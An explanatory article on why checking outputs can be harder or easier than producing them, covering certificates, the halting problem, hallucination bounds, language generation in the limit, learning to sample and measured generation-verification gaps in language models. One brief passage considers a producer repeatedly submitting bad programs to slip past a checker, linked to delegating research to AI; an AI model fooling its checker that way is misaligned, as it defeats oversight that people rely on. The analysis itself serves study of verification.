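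This example depends on an unproved assumption, because secure public-key encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP. The difficulty also depends on who checks, since the holder of the private key can decrypt both ciphertexts and compare them.

### Certificates

The producer can make the check easy for everyone by also handing over b, r and s, though this reveals the secret bit. The checker then computes Enc(b, r) and Enc(b, s) and sees whether they match the two ciphertexts. Such extra information is called a *certificate*. The producer already has it, having chosen the bit and the coins before making the ciphertexts, whereas a checker without it has to work backwards from the ciphertexts.

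Software testers use the same idea on programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A tester can choose the settings first and then write a formula that is true under those settings. The settings are the certificate. Without them, deciding whether an arbitrary formula can be made true is NP-complete.

Yu and colleagues prove that every polynomial-time generator has certificates of this kind. In the simplest case, the certificate is the generator's random bits, because anyone can rerun the generator on them and check whether it produces the same output. Their definition requires a generator to be able to produce every valid output, which is stricter than requiring it to return one, but rerunning works in both cases.

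Rerunning the generator catches none of its errors, just as a classifier catches none of its errors by checking its own labels. A rerun is proof of validity only if the generator never makes mistakes, as is true of the encryption procedure.

### Programs that halt

Another example needs no unproved assumption. The task is to write a program that eventually halts, and a single line that prints a word is enough. A checker would have to decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the checker's verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and halting if it is "loops", so the checker would be wrong about that program.

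Yu and colleagues prove that a single generator can give every halting program some chance of appearing, so the producer isn't limited to trivial programs. The generator can, for example, pick a program and a number t at random and run the program for t steps. If the program halts by then, the generator outputs it. Otherwise it outputs a fixed program that is sure to halt. The number t is a certificate, since a checker can also run the program for t steps. But some short programs run for so long before halting that nobody could carry out this check.

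Critics of the example reply that a checker can reject a doubtful program and ask for another. A program without loops or recursion (parts that call themselves) always halts, so a checker can accept only programs of that kind. It will reject many programs that halt but never accept one that doesn't. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need an instrument that can distinguish 6.0000001 inches from 6, because they can ask for a taller pile.

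This reply works if the producer can meet the stricter standard. In the encryption task it can, by including a certificate every time. For other tasks, the standard may exclude the outputs people want. For example, a program without loops or recursion can't do much useful work. Asking for a proof that the program halts would allow more programs, but the producer would also have to find the proof.

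Critics also point out that someone who receives a program only needs to check that program, and Turing's theorem doesn't show that any single program is hard to check. Either "halts" or "loops" is correct for each program, so a checker that always gave the correct one would be right about that program, even if nobody knew which one it was. On this view, the example matters in practice only if people receive outputs that are easier to produce than to check.

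The encryption task meets that condition. If a producer makes only valid pairs, a checker that accepts everything makes no mistakes. But if half the pairs are fakes that hide different bits, no efficient checker can do noticeably better than guessing unless it has a certificate or the private key. The fakes take no more work to make than the valid pairs.

Asking for another output is also less safe when the producer is trying to fool the checker. If each bad program has an independent 1% chance of getting past the checker, a producer with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Defenders of checking reply that a second reviewer can look for flaws, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Confirming that no flaws remain is harder, which is one reason people disagree about delegating research to AI.

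### One output or every output

Much of the disagreement over the halting example comes from the words "for every". A producer has to succeed for every input x, but it chooses the output, so it can pick an easy one. A checker has to be right for every combination of input x and output y, and someone else chooses y. This adds little work in classification, because there may be only ten labels to check.

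Both replies to the halting example relax the checker's task. If the checker may reject doubtful programs, it must still reject every invalid output, but it needs to accept just one valid output that the producer can find. If the checker judges only the program it receives, it needs to be right only about the outputs that a particular producer supplies. A checker that meets the second requirement for one producer may fail with another, or with the same producer after that producer learns what the checker accepts.

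In some tasks, the definition of a valid output contains a second "for every". A program is secure if it behaves as intended on every possible input. A single input that breaks the program is a certificate that it is insecure. Security has no such simple certificate, because a program that handles a million inputs correctly may still fail on the next. The programmer can't try every input, but can build the program from parts whose behaviour is well understood and record why the combination is safe. A checker who receives only the code has to reconstruct that reasoning.

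## Learning to produce and learning to recognise

Someone who checks a factorisation or a Hamiltonian cycle knows the rule that makes it valid. Nobody has written down such a rule for good English or for true statements about people, so a language model has to learn from examples, mostly text that people chose to write. A learner can try to produce valid outputs or to recognise them, and two theorems seem to conflict about which is harder. One shows how to turn any well-trained producer into a recogniser, so producing looks at least as hard as recognising. The other gives a way to produce new strings from languages that no learner can identify.

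### Turning a producer into a recogniser

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare how often a language model produces invalid text with how well the same model can answer the question "Is this valid?". They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text follows a distribution p and contains no errors. The trained model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ gives to E.

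The yes/no test draws half of its strings from p and half uniformly at random from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts a string x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. If this classifier errs on a share err_iiv of the test (for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted strings. If the classifier errs on 10% of the test, |V|/|E| is 1% and δ is 2%, then at least 17% of the model's outputs are invalid.

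The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An invalid string that the classifier wrongly accepts appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model outputs it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. For wrong rejections, suppose the classifier rejects strings that make up a share q of the training text, and so q/2 of the test. The model gives rejected strings a total probability of at least q − δ. The valid strings among them account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each rejected string has probability at most 1/|E|. The model therefore outputs rejected strings that are invalid with probability at least q − δ − |V|/|E|.

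When there are many valid outputs, a producer's answers alone don't yield a checker. This reduction works because it also uses the producer's probabilities, and because the test is fairly easy, with valid strings that are typical of the training text and invalid ones that are random. The classifier could reject an excellent summary whose unusual style puts its probability below 1/|E|. The bound also becomes uninformative when valid strings are as common as errors. For "Name an odd number", |V|/|E| is 1, which cancels even the 50% error rate of a classifier that guesses.

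For prompts, Kalai and colleagues replace |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of invalid ones. When each prompt has exactly one right answer among C options, they prove, without either correction, that err is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the error rate of the best classifier that can be built from any model of the same type. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". The last two words before the gap are identical, so no classifier built from such a model has an error rate below 50%. With C = 2, the model must therefore complete at least half of these sentences wrongly.

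### Birthdays that appear once

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large δ. It gives all its probability to an answer that is much rarer in the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the accepted strings too much or too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its fit to the training text. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will end up with a small δ. Later training can undo this, so the theorem concerns models that have just been trained on text.

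Birthdays illustrate the errors that come with a small δ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model can reliably give the right date only if it appeared in the training data.

The share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once indicates how often a model will be asked for a birthday that was not in its training data. If we remove one training example at random, its fact is missing from the remaining data exactly when it occurred only once. The next example from the same source is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its fact is new is about equal to that share. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to bound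 the error rate of models without prompts.

Kalai and colleagues' version includes prompts and "I don't know" answers. With N training examples, of which a share sr are birthdays seen once, it gives

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with probability at least 99%. The 2 counts the valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), and the 364 counts the wrong dates. For 100 million examples and sr = 20%, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 errs at least 18% of the time. The bound is nearly tight, because an efficient method that memorises the known birthdays and guesses the others errs at most about 20.1% of the time.

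The argument doesn't apply to every false statement. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to get facts wrong that appear repeatedly in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. Models have made both kinds of error, so other causes, such as limited capacity, must contribute.

### Producing strings from an unidentified language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner with far less information. They define a *language* as any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a target language K from a list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string in K eventually appears. The learner can test whether a given string belongs to a given Lᵢ, but it doesn't know which language is K, and it isn't told whether its outputs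 are right.

In the older version of this game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to name the language after each example, and succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. Gold proved this impossible even for some simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the families for which it is possible. For example, it is impossible when the candidates are all infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, whether they have a first element or extend in both directions. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up". It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. The learner must eventually make each of these guesses, because otherwise the adversary could continue upwards forever and that guess would be the right answer. But if the adversary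 keeps adding negative integers forever, every integer appears, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

In the same game, the learner can easily produce new members of K without knowing which progression K is. Once it has seen 7 and 10, it can output 13, 16 and 19, because every progression that contains 7 and 10 also contains those.

With other lists, the remaining candidates may have no new string in common. The learner could instead work through the list, producing strings from each language until an example rules it out. But if a language that contains all of K plus other strings comes before K on the list, no example will ever rule it out, and the learner may produce invalid strings forever.

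Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller languages. They call a language *critical* if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. The algorithm produces new strings from the last critical language it finds. Suppose the list is

1. all positive integers,
2. multiples of 3,
3. multiples of 2,
4. multiples of 4,

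and K is the multiples of 2. After the example 12, all four languages are possible, but only the first two are critical, because the multiples of 2 don't lie inside the multiples of 3. The algorithm outputs 3, which is wrong. The example 4 then rules out the multiples of 3, so the multiples of 4 become the last critical language and the algorithm outputs 8, which is right. If 6 appears next, it rules out the multiples of 4, and the algorithm moves to the multiples of 2.

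The same thing happens with an infinite list, where the algorithm considers the first t languages after t examples. Only finitely many languages come before K. For each one that doesn't contain all of K, some string of K rules it out, and once those strings have appeared, K stays critical. Any critical language later in the list must lie inside K, so everything the algorithm produces from then on is valid. The theorem therefore holds for every countable collection, meaning every collection that can be put in a numbered list.

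For a finite list of candidate languages, a fixed number of examples, known in advance, is enough to start producing valid strings, but no fixed number is enough to identify the language. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", an adversary can show even-length strings for as long as it likes, which leaves the learner unable to tell which candidate is correct. A learner that outputs only even-length strings is still always right, because they are valid in both languages.

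### Valid strings and representative ones

Kalai and colleagues' bound is informative when the model's outputs at least roughly follow the training distribution, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem requires only that the producer generate a new valid string each time.

Suppose the training text contains both statements of people's birthdays and statements that the writer doesn't know somebody's birthday, and that both kinds count as valid. A producer that names a new person each time and adds "I don't know this person's birthday" always outputs something new and valid. A producer that imitates the training text also has to state birthdays. It will sometimes have to guess the birthdays of people it has never read about, and about 364 in 365 of those guesses will be wrong.

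If "I don't know" isn't allowed, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't help either. With infinitely many people and 365 possible dates for each, there are uncountably many possible sets of true birthdays, so no numbered list contains them all. Knowing any number of birthdays gives the learner no information about the next one.

Even where the theorem applies, the algorithm may keep moving to smaller languages and eventually produce only a narrow part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the trade-off between validity and breadth. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

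Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the producer make errors forever and limit only how often. A producer that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but their share of all steps falls to zero. Countable collections don't need this allowance, because a producer can always succeed on them with finitely many errors. But for some uncountable collections, a producer can bring its error rate down to zero, though none can ever stop making errors. For every error rate above zero, there is also a collection for which that rate is the lowest a producer can achieve. There is even a collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

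Allowing more errors doesn't always let a producer cover more of the target language. For countable collections, a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the target in the long run, which is the best possible guarantee because the adversary may reveal the other half itself. Panigrahi and colleagues found an uncountable collection for which a producer can succeed with finitely many errors but can cover only a vanishing share of the target, however high an error rate it is allowed.

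### When the search takes too long

Kleinberg and Mullainathan set no limit on how many examples or how much computation the learner needs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) show how much difficulty this can hide in *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*. They use a *random oracle* H, an idealised random function that everyone can query. Each language has a secret seed b of λ bits and contains one string for each index i, made up of λ, i and the random value H(b, i). Anyone who knows the seed can check a string with one query.

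A producer with unlimited queries makes no mistakes. Before receiving the first example, it searches for an index at which all 2^λ languages have the same value and outputs the corresponding string. After that, it only needs an index at which the languages that fit the examples so far agree. There are infinitely many such indices, but they are rare. With 128-bit seeds, two languages agree at only about one index in 3 × 10³⁸.

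For each producer limited to polynomially many queries per output, there is a constant c > 0 such that, whenever λ is large enough, some target language causes it to make more than 2^(cλ) mistakes on average. Roughly half or more of its outputs are mistakes over an exponentially long initial run. The result depends on the random oracle and might not hold if H were replaced with a real hash function.

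### Why a good recogniser can be a useless producer

Recognition errors are also counted as a share of all strings, while production errors are counted as a share of the strings produced. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 zeros and ones. Suppose 1,000 of them are valid. A recogniser that always answers "invalid" is wrong on only about 0.1% of all strings, but it leaves a producer with nothing to output. A recogniser that accepts the 1,000 valid strings and 1,000 invalid ones is also wrong on about 0.1%, but half of the strings it accepts are invalid. To keep invalid outputs to 1%, a recogniser that accepts every valid string can wrongly accept only about ten others, which is an error rate of about 0.001%.

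An *additive* error guarantee limits mistakes as a share of all strings, while a *multiplicative* one limits them relative to the number of valid strings. The two are similar when a large share of all strings is valid, and they differ more as valid strings become rarer. Standard theories of learning to recognise give additive guarantees, but a producer needs a multiplicative one. Kalai and colleagues' test avoids this problem because half of its strings are valid, so a classifier that always answered "invalid" would err on 50% of them.

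When valid strings are rare, a producer that has to find them by guessing takes far too long, even with a perfect recogniser to check each guess.

### Learning to sample

Kearns and colleagues distinguished generators, which produce samples, from evaluators, which compute probabilities, and considered how to learn each from examples. Tewari notes that unlimited computation can convert either into the other, so the distinction is about efficiency.

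Researchers now use the term *learning to sample* for learning a generator. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) gives a case in which learning to sample is hard even though the distribution's parameters are easy to learn. Ising models are distributions over networks of two-valued variables that influence their neighbours. In this case, an efficient learner can identify the distribution without being able to sample from it, which is the reverse of the progressions game, where the learner could produce without identifying the language.

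*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies languages made of strings of n bits. The learner receives random valid strings and must build a sampler whose outputs are nearly uniform over all the valid ones. Repeating the examples isn't enough, because a learner that has seen 100 of a million valid strings would miss 99.99% of the language. With unlimited computation, the number of examples needed to learn to sample grows with the same measure of a class's complexity as the number needed to learn to recognise valid strings, so the separations below concern computing time.

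An earlier method by De, Diakonikolas and Servedio learns to sample efficiently if three tools are available:

- an *online learner*, which judges strings one at a time in any order an adversary chooses, hears the right answer after each, and makes few mistakes in total,
- procedures that sample from and count the valid strings of any rule in the class, given its description,
- a learner that recognises valid strings using approximate averages over the data.

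Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the online learner isn't always necessary. They adapt a class that Avrim Blum constructed in 1994, in which a secret seed determines a long numbered series of special strings. Some of these are valid, in a random-looking pattern, and all other strings are invalid. Given any special string, one can quickly compute every later one and whether it is valid, but not the earlier ones.

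A learner can sample by taking the lowest-numbered string among the examples, computing randomly chosen later ones, and outputting those that are valid. This misses only the valid strings that come before the starting point. With 300 random examples, the chance of missing more than 1% of the valid strings is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the adversary presents the series from last to first, each string comes before all those the learner has seen, and an efficient online learner can do little better than guess whether it is valid. The proof assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The difficulty comes from the adversary's ordering, since Blum showed that an efficient learner can recognise the valid strings in this class from random labelled examples.

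Kalavasis and colleagues also replace the online learner with a more ordinary tool, a procedure that finds the rule in the class that best fits a set of labelled examples. Their method narrows down the language in rounds:

1. Find a rule that accepts all the examples. It may be far too broad.
2. Sample strings from this rule and label them "invalid". If the rule is much too broad, these labels will almost certainly be right.
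3. Find a rule that accepts the examples and rejects the new strings, and keep only the strings that both rules accept.
4. Repeat with the strings that remain, until they are not too many times more numerous than the valid ones.

Each round is very likely to at least halve the set, so n rounds are enough. This narrowing turns an additive guarantee into a multiplicative one. If the method narrows the 1,048,576 strings to 10,000 that include the 1,000 valid ones, a recogniser that errs on 0.1% of those 10,000 makes only ten mistakes.

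The method has to sample from the *intersection* of several rules, the set of strings that all of them accept, which can be harder than sampling from each rule separately. To prove that this requirement matters, Kalavasis and colleagues use a class based on digital signatures, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped them construct. A random seed produces a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The proof assumes a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature and no efficient attacker who has seen signatures on random messages can forge one on a new message.

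Each rule in the class consists of a public key and a seed. If the seed produced the key, the valid strings are the correctly signed messages. Otherwise, they also include every wrongly signed message, marked with the seed. Anyone who knows the rule can easily sample from it. If the seed produced the key, they can use it to compute the secret key and sign a random message. Otherwise, they can pick a message and a signature at random and, if the signature is wrong, mark the string with the seed.

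Now suppose the target rule has the right seed, so the learner sees only correctly signed messages. It can recognise valid strings perfectly by reading the public key from any example and checking signatures. It can also easily find a rule that fits the examples, because a rule with any wrong seed fits them. But if signatures are 256 bits long, only one in 2²⁵⁶ of the strings accepted by such a rule is correctly signed, so sampling from it is useless. A successful sampler would have to output correctly signed messages that weren't among the examples, which is forgery. Intersecting the rules for two wrong seeds removes all the wrongly signed messages, because the two seeds' marks differ, but sampling from what remains still requires forgery.

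## What has been measured in language models

Kalavasis and colleagues had to construct a special class of languages to separate perfect recognition from production. In language models the two abilities differ even on simple questions, such as the final score of a basketball game, though neither is perfect. Researchers call the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them the *generation-verification gap*. They measure it in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

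Davidson and colleagues sort these gaps into three kinds. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can't recall a name but recognises it on hearing it. A *computational* gap arises when finding an answer takes more work than checking it, as with finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph. An *aesthetic* gap appears when a model rates a stronger model's writing above its own but can't match it. Factual gaps are the easiest to study, because each answer is clearly right or wrong and experimenters can trace it to particular sentences in the training text.

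### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the developers knows how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used invented ones. They had a language model write 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text contained ten paraphrases of each fact and no questions. They asked the trained model for the cure, asked it whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and offered a wrong drug that it had to reject. To offset any tendency to agree, they asked both whether a candidate was correct and whether it was incorrect.

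Researchers trained two sizes of model from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). In every family, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could judge candidate answers well above chance but produce almost no correct answers itself. The gap usually closed with more training, but in the smaller Phi-4 model it lasted throughout. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not show where the gap opened or closed.

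The experimenters next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Larger models and those that had trained longer on the invented facts retained the most ability to verify them.

In a third phase, they replaced the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. The models now gave the new drug and almost never the old one when asked for the cure, but they accepted both when asked to judge. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. The models had seen each answer stated as true and had never seen the old one denied. Accepting both cures isn't contradictory, since a disease can have two, but accepting both answers is a mistake for facts that allow only one at a time, such as who holds an office.

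These models had already finished their main training, and the new sentences stated each fact outright. Ordinary web text is messier, so the experiment doesn't settle how models learn facts from it.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for real facts, using three OpenAI models (GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.4 Nano) and three Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The press writes a great deal about share prices, less about individual games and very little about old lottery draws.

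The models could neither produce nor verify facts with little coverage. With more coverage, they could verify facts but not produce them, and with enough they could do both. Lottery numbers did not reach this last stage in any year.

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, and only Bob's with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so its verdicts don't resolve the disagreement.

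GPT 5.4's verdicts were right 84% of the time on average, while it produced the correct answer 50% of the time. The difference between these figures overstates the gap, because random guessing would get half the verdicts right. A fairer baseline is the checker from the classification proof, which compares each candidate with the model's own answer. When that answer is right, the checker judges both the correct and the wrong candidate correctly. When it is wrong, the checker rejects both, so only one verdict is right (unless the wrong candidate happens to match the model's answer). If the model produces a share p of the answers correctly, this checker is right about (1 + p)/2 of the time on average, or 75% for the basketball games. GPT 5.4's 84% is higher, so it had some information about the game scores that it couldn't turn into an answer.

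Averaged over all three kinds of fact, this advantage disappears:

| Model | Right answers produced | Score from comparison alone | Measured verification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 72.5% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 68% | 67% |

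GPT 5.4 beat the baseline on the 2013 games, so it must have fallen short of it on other facts, where it would have judged better by answering the question itself and comparing its answer with the one given. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest raw gap in the table, 39 percentage points, although its verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

The models were evidently not making this comparison internally, because they made different kinds of errors than a comparison checker would. A comparison checker built from GPT 5.4 would accept only 45% of correct candidates and reject nearly all wrong ones, whereas GPT 5.4 itself accepted 82% of the correct candidates and rejected 64% of the wrong ones.

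### Why the classification proof still holds

The proof applies to basketball games because each has one final score. It describes a procedure of calling the solver and comparing its answer with the proposed one, but doesn't imply that a trained network does this when asked whether a score is right. Asking for a score and asking whether one is right are different prompts, and training can improve the network's response to one before the other. A user can still carry out the procedure by asking the network for the score and comparing it with the proposed one.

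Being good at checking these scores also does not give a model a way to produce them. Changing each team's score by one to ten points, up or down, gives 400 wrong final scores near the right one. A model that wrongly accepts 12% of them would accept 48, so searching through them would not identify the real result.

### How the candidates change the score

The verification score also depends on how often the candidates are wrong. Let α be the share of wrong candidates, a the share of right candidates that the model accepts and r the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The model's score is

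U = (1 − α)a + αr.

A checker that always gives the commoner verdict scores 1 − α or α, whichever is larger. Davidson and colleagues subtract that number from U. For GPT 5.4 on the basketball games, a is 0.80 and r is 0.88, which gives:

| Wrong candidates | Model's score | Always the commoner verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.8% | 90% | −9.2 points |
| 50% | 84% | 50% | +34 points |
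| 90% | 87.2% | 90% | −2.8 points |

The same model is useful when half the candidates are wrong, but when only one in ten is wrong, it scores worse than a checker that accepts every candidate. It could still be worth using then. Among 100 candidates with ten wrong, it would catch about nine of the wrong ones but also reject 18 right ones, while the checker that accepts everything would catch none. The correction gives both kinds of error equal weight.

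A model's score at checking answers also depends on which wrong answers the experimenters choose. For the capital of France, "London" is harder to reject than "Banana". In one test, models judged whether a given song held a given rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They rejected random top-ten songs more often than songs that had held the same rank in a nearby week, and songs from one week before or after were the hardest to reject. Testing only with random songs would have missed this weakness.

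Different judges may also miss different kinds of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares seven judges on correct and deliberately flawed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge overall, was the worst at spotting answers that left something out, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini tied for best. The exact ranking on omissions is uncertain, because the judges' scores differed by only ten points and each score was based on just 50 items.

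More reasoning can make a model more lenient when it judges answers without making it much more accurate. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 Mini from low to medium, the share of correct candidate answers it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of wrong ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. The share of facts it could produce hardly changed.

### Grading answers to mathematics problems

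Chandak and colleagues measured how closely several ways of grading agree with true correctness. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, answered the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions whose final answers software can check. The measure of agreement was Scott's π,

π = (P − C)/(1 − C),

where P is the observed rate of agreement and C the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

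| Way of grading | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judges each multiple-choice option separately | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B picks one option from the list | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B, but it graded much less accurately without a reference than the small model did with one. If about half the answers are right, a π of 0.72 means agreement on 86% of answers, and 0.97 means agreement on more than 98%. The small model was only matching answers to the reference, so its score is little evidence of whether it could verify an answer on its own.

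The multiple-choice rows compare whether the model chose the correct option with whether it had answered the same question correctly without options. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option for a question it had failed to answer when no options were given. The options give away information, as the experiments with hidden questions had already shown.

When the model judged the options separately, it passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. It passed about 50% of the questions, and it answered about 52% correctly without options. Although these averages are close, a π of 0.43 implies that the two results agree on only about 71% of the questions. The rest are split about equally between questions the model answered correctly but misjudged and questions where the reverse happened. Each question has one right answer, so a perfect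 solver would also be a perfect checker. Even on such questions, a model's ability to answer can differ considerably from its ability to judge when the average scores are nearly equal.

### Checking proofs

A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, so checking a proof requires judging every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough support. They marked 58% of the steps correct.

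The benchmark's main score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. GPT-5 reached 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6% and GPT-4.1 56.2%. The weak judges failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Judges that were better at solving hard problems tended to be better at catching errors, which suggests that checking a proof takes some of the ability needed to write one.

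The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own work. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but a judge that accepts every step already matches the solving score. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, for example, that judge is right about six. Each error a judge catches adds one to its score, and each correct step it rejects subtracts one. A judging score above the solving score therefore shows only that the model correctly rejected more steps than it wrongly rejected.

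Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on them, or Gemini may be worse at finding its own errors.

Extra reasoning helped more here than it did with facts. The open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort on a stricter average that penalises lopsided judges. A majority vote over many quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement.

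Tests on later models gave similar results. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judge whole proofs that people had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were more likely to accept flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument, or supplied a missing step themselves and accepted the proof as complete.

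The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points because it made the model reject correct proofs. A more useful prompt told the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, which made use of the model's tendency to fill gaps. Naik and colleagues combined this kind of prompt with others, ran the model 12 times on each proof and accepted it if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. A low verification score may therefore be due to a poor prompt rather than a lack of ability.

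### Recognising a route without finding one

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a model learning to verify answers without learning to generate them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on descriptions of networks that contain a Hamiltonian cycle. Each description came with two orderings of the network's points, one that forms such a cycle and one that doesn't. Training raised the probability of the right ordering relative to the wrong one.

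The experimenters scored each ordering y for a network x by how much its probability had grown since training began:

reward = β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)).

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a positive constant. On new networks, the right ordering received the higher reward 99.3% of the time. But the model never generated a correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

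The reward depends on the factor by which training raises an answer's probability, so an answer can have a high reward and still be very unlikely. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct cycle from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴ and leaves that of a wrong one unchanged. The correct cycle now has the higher reward, but producing it would still take about 10¹⁴ samples. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). The test was closer to discrimination than to verification, because the model compared two orderings and never had to accept or reject one on its own.

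A model's raw probabilities can also suggest a gap between producing and checking answers where none exists. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples of a noble gas, but a model is far more likely to name helium. Likewise, "heart attack" is more common than "myocardial infarction", though both are right. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer.

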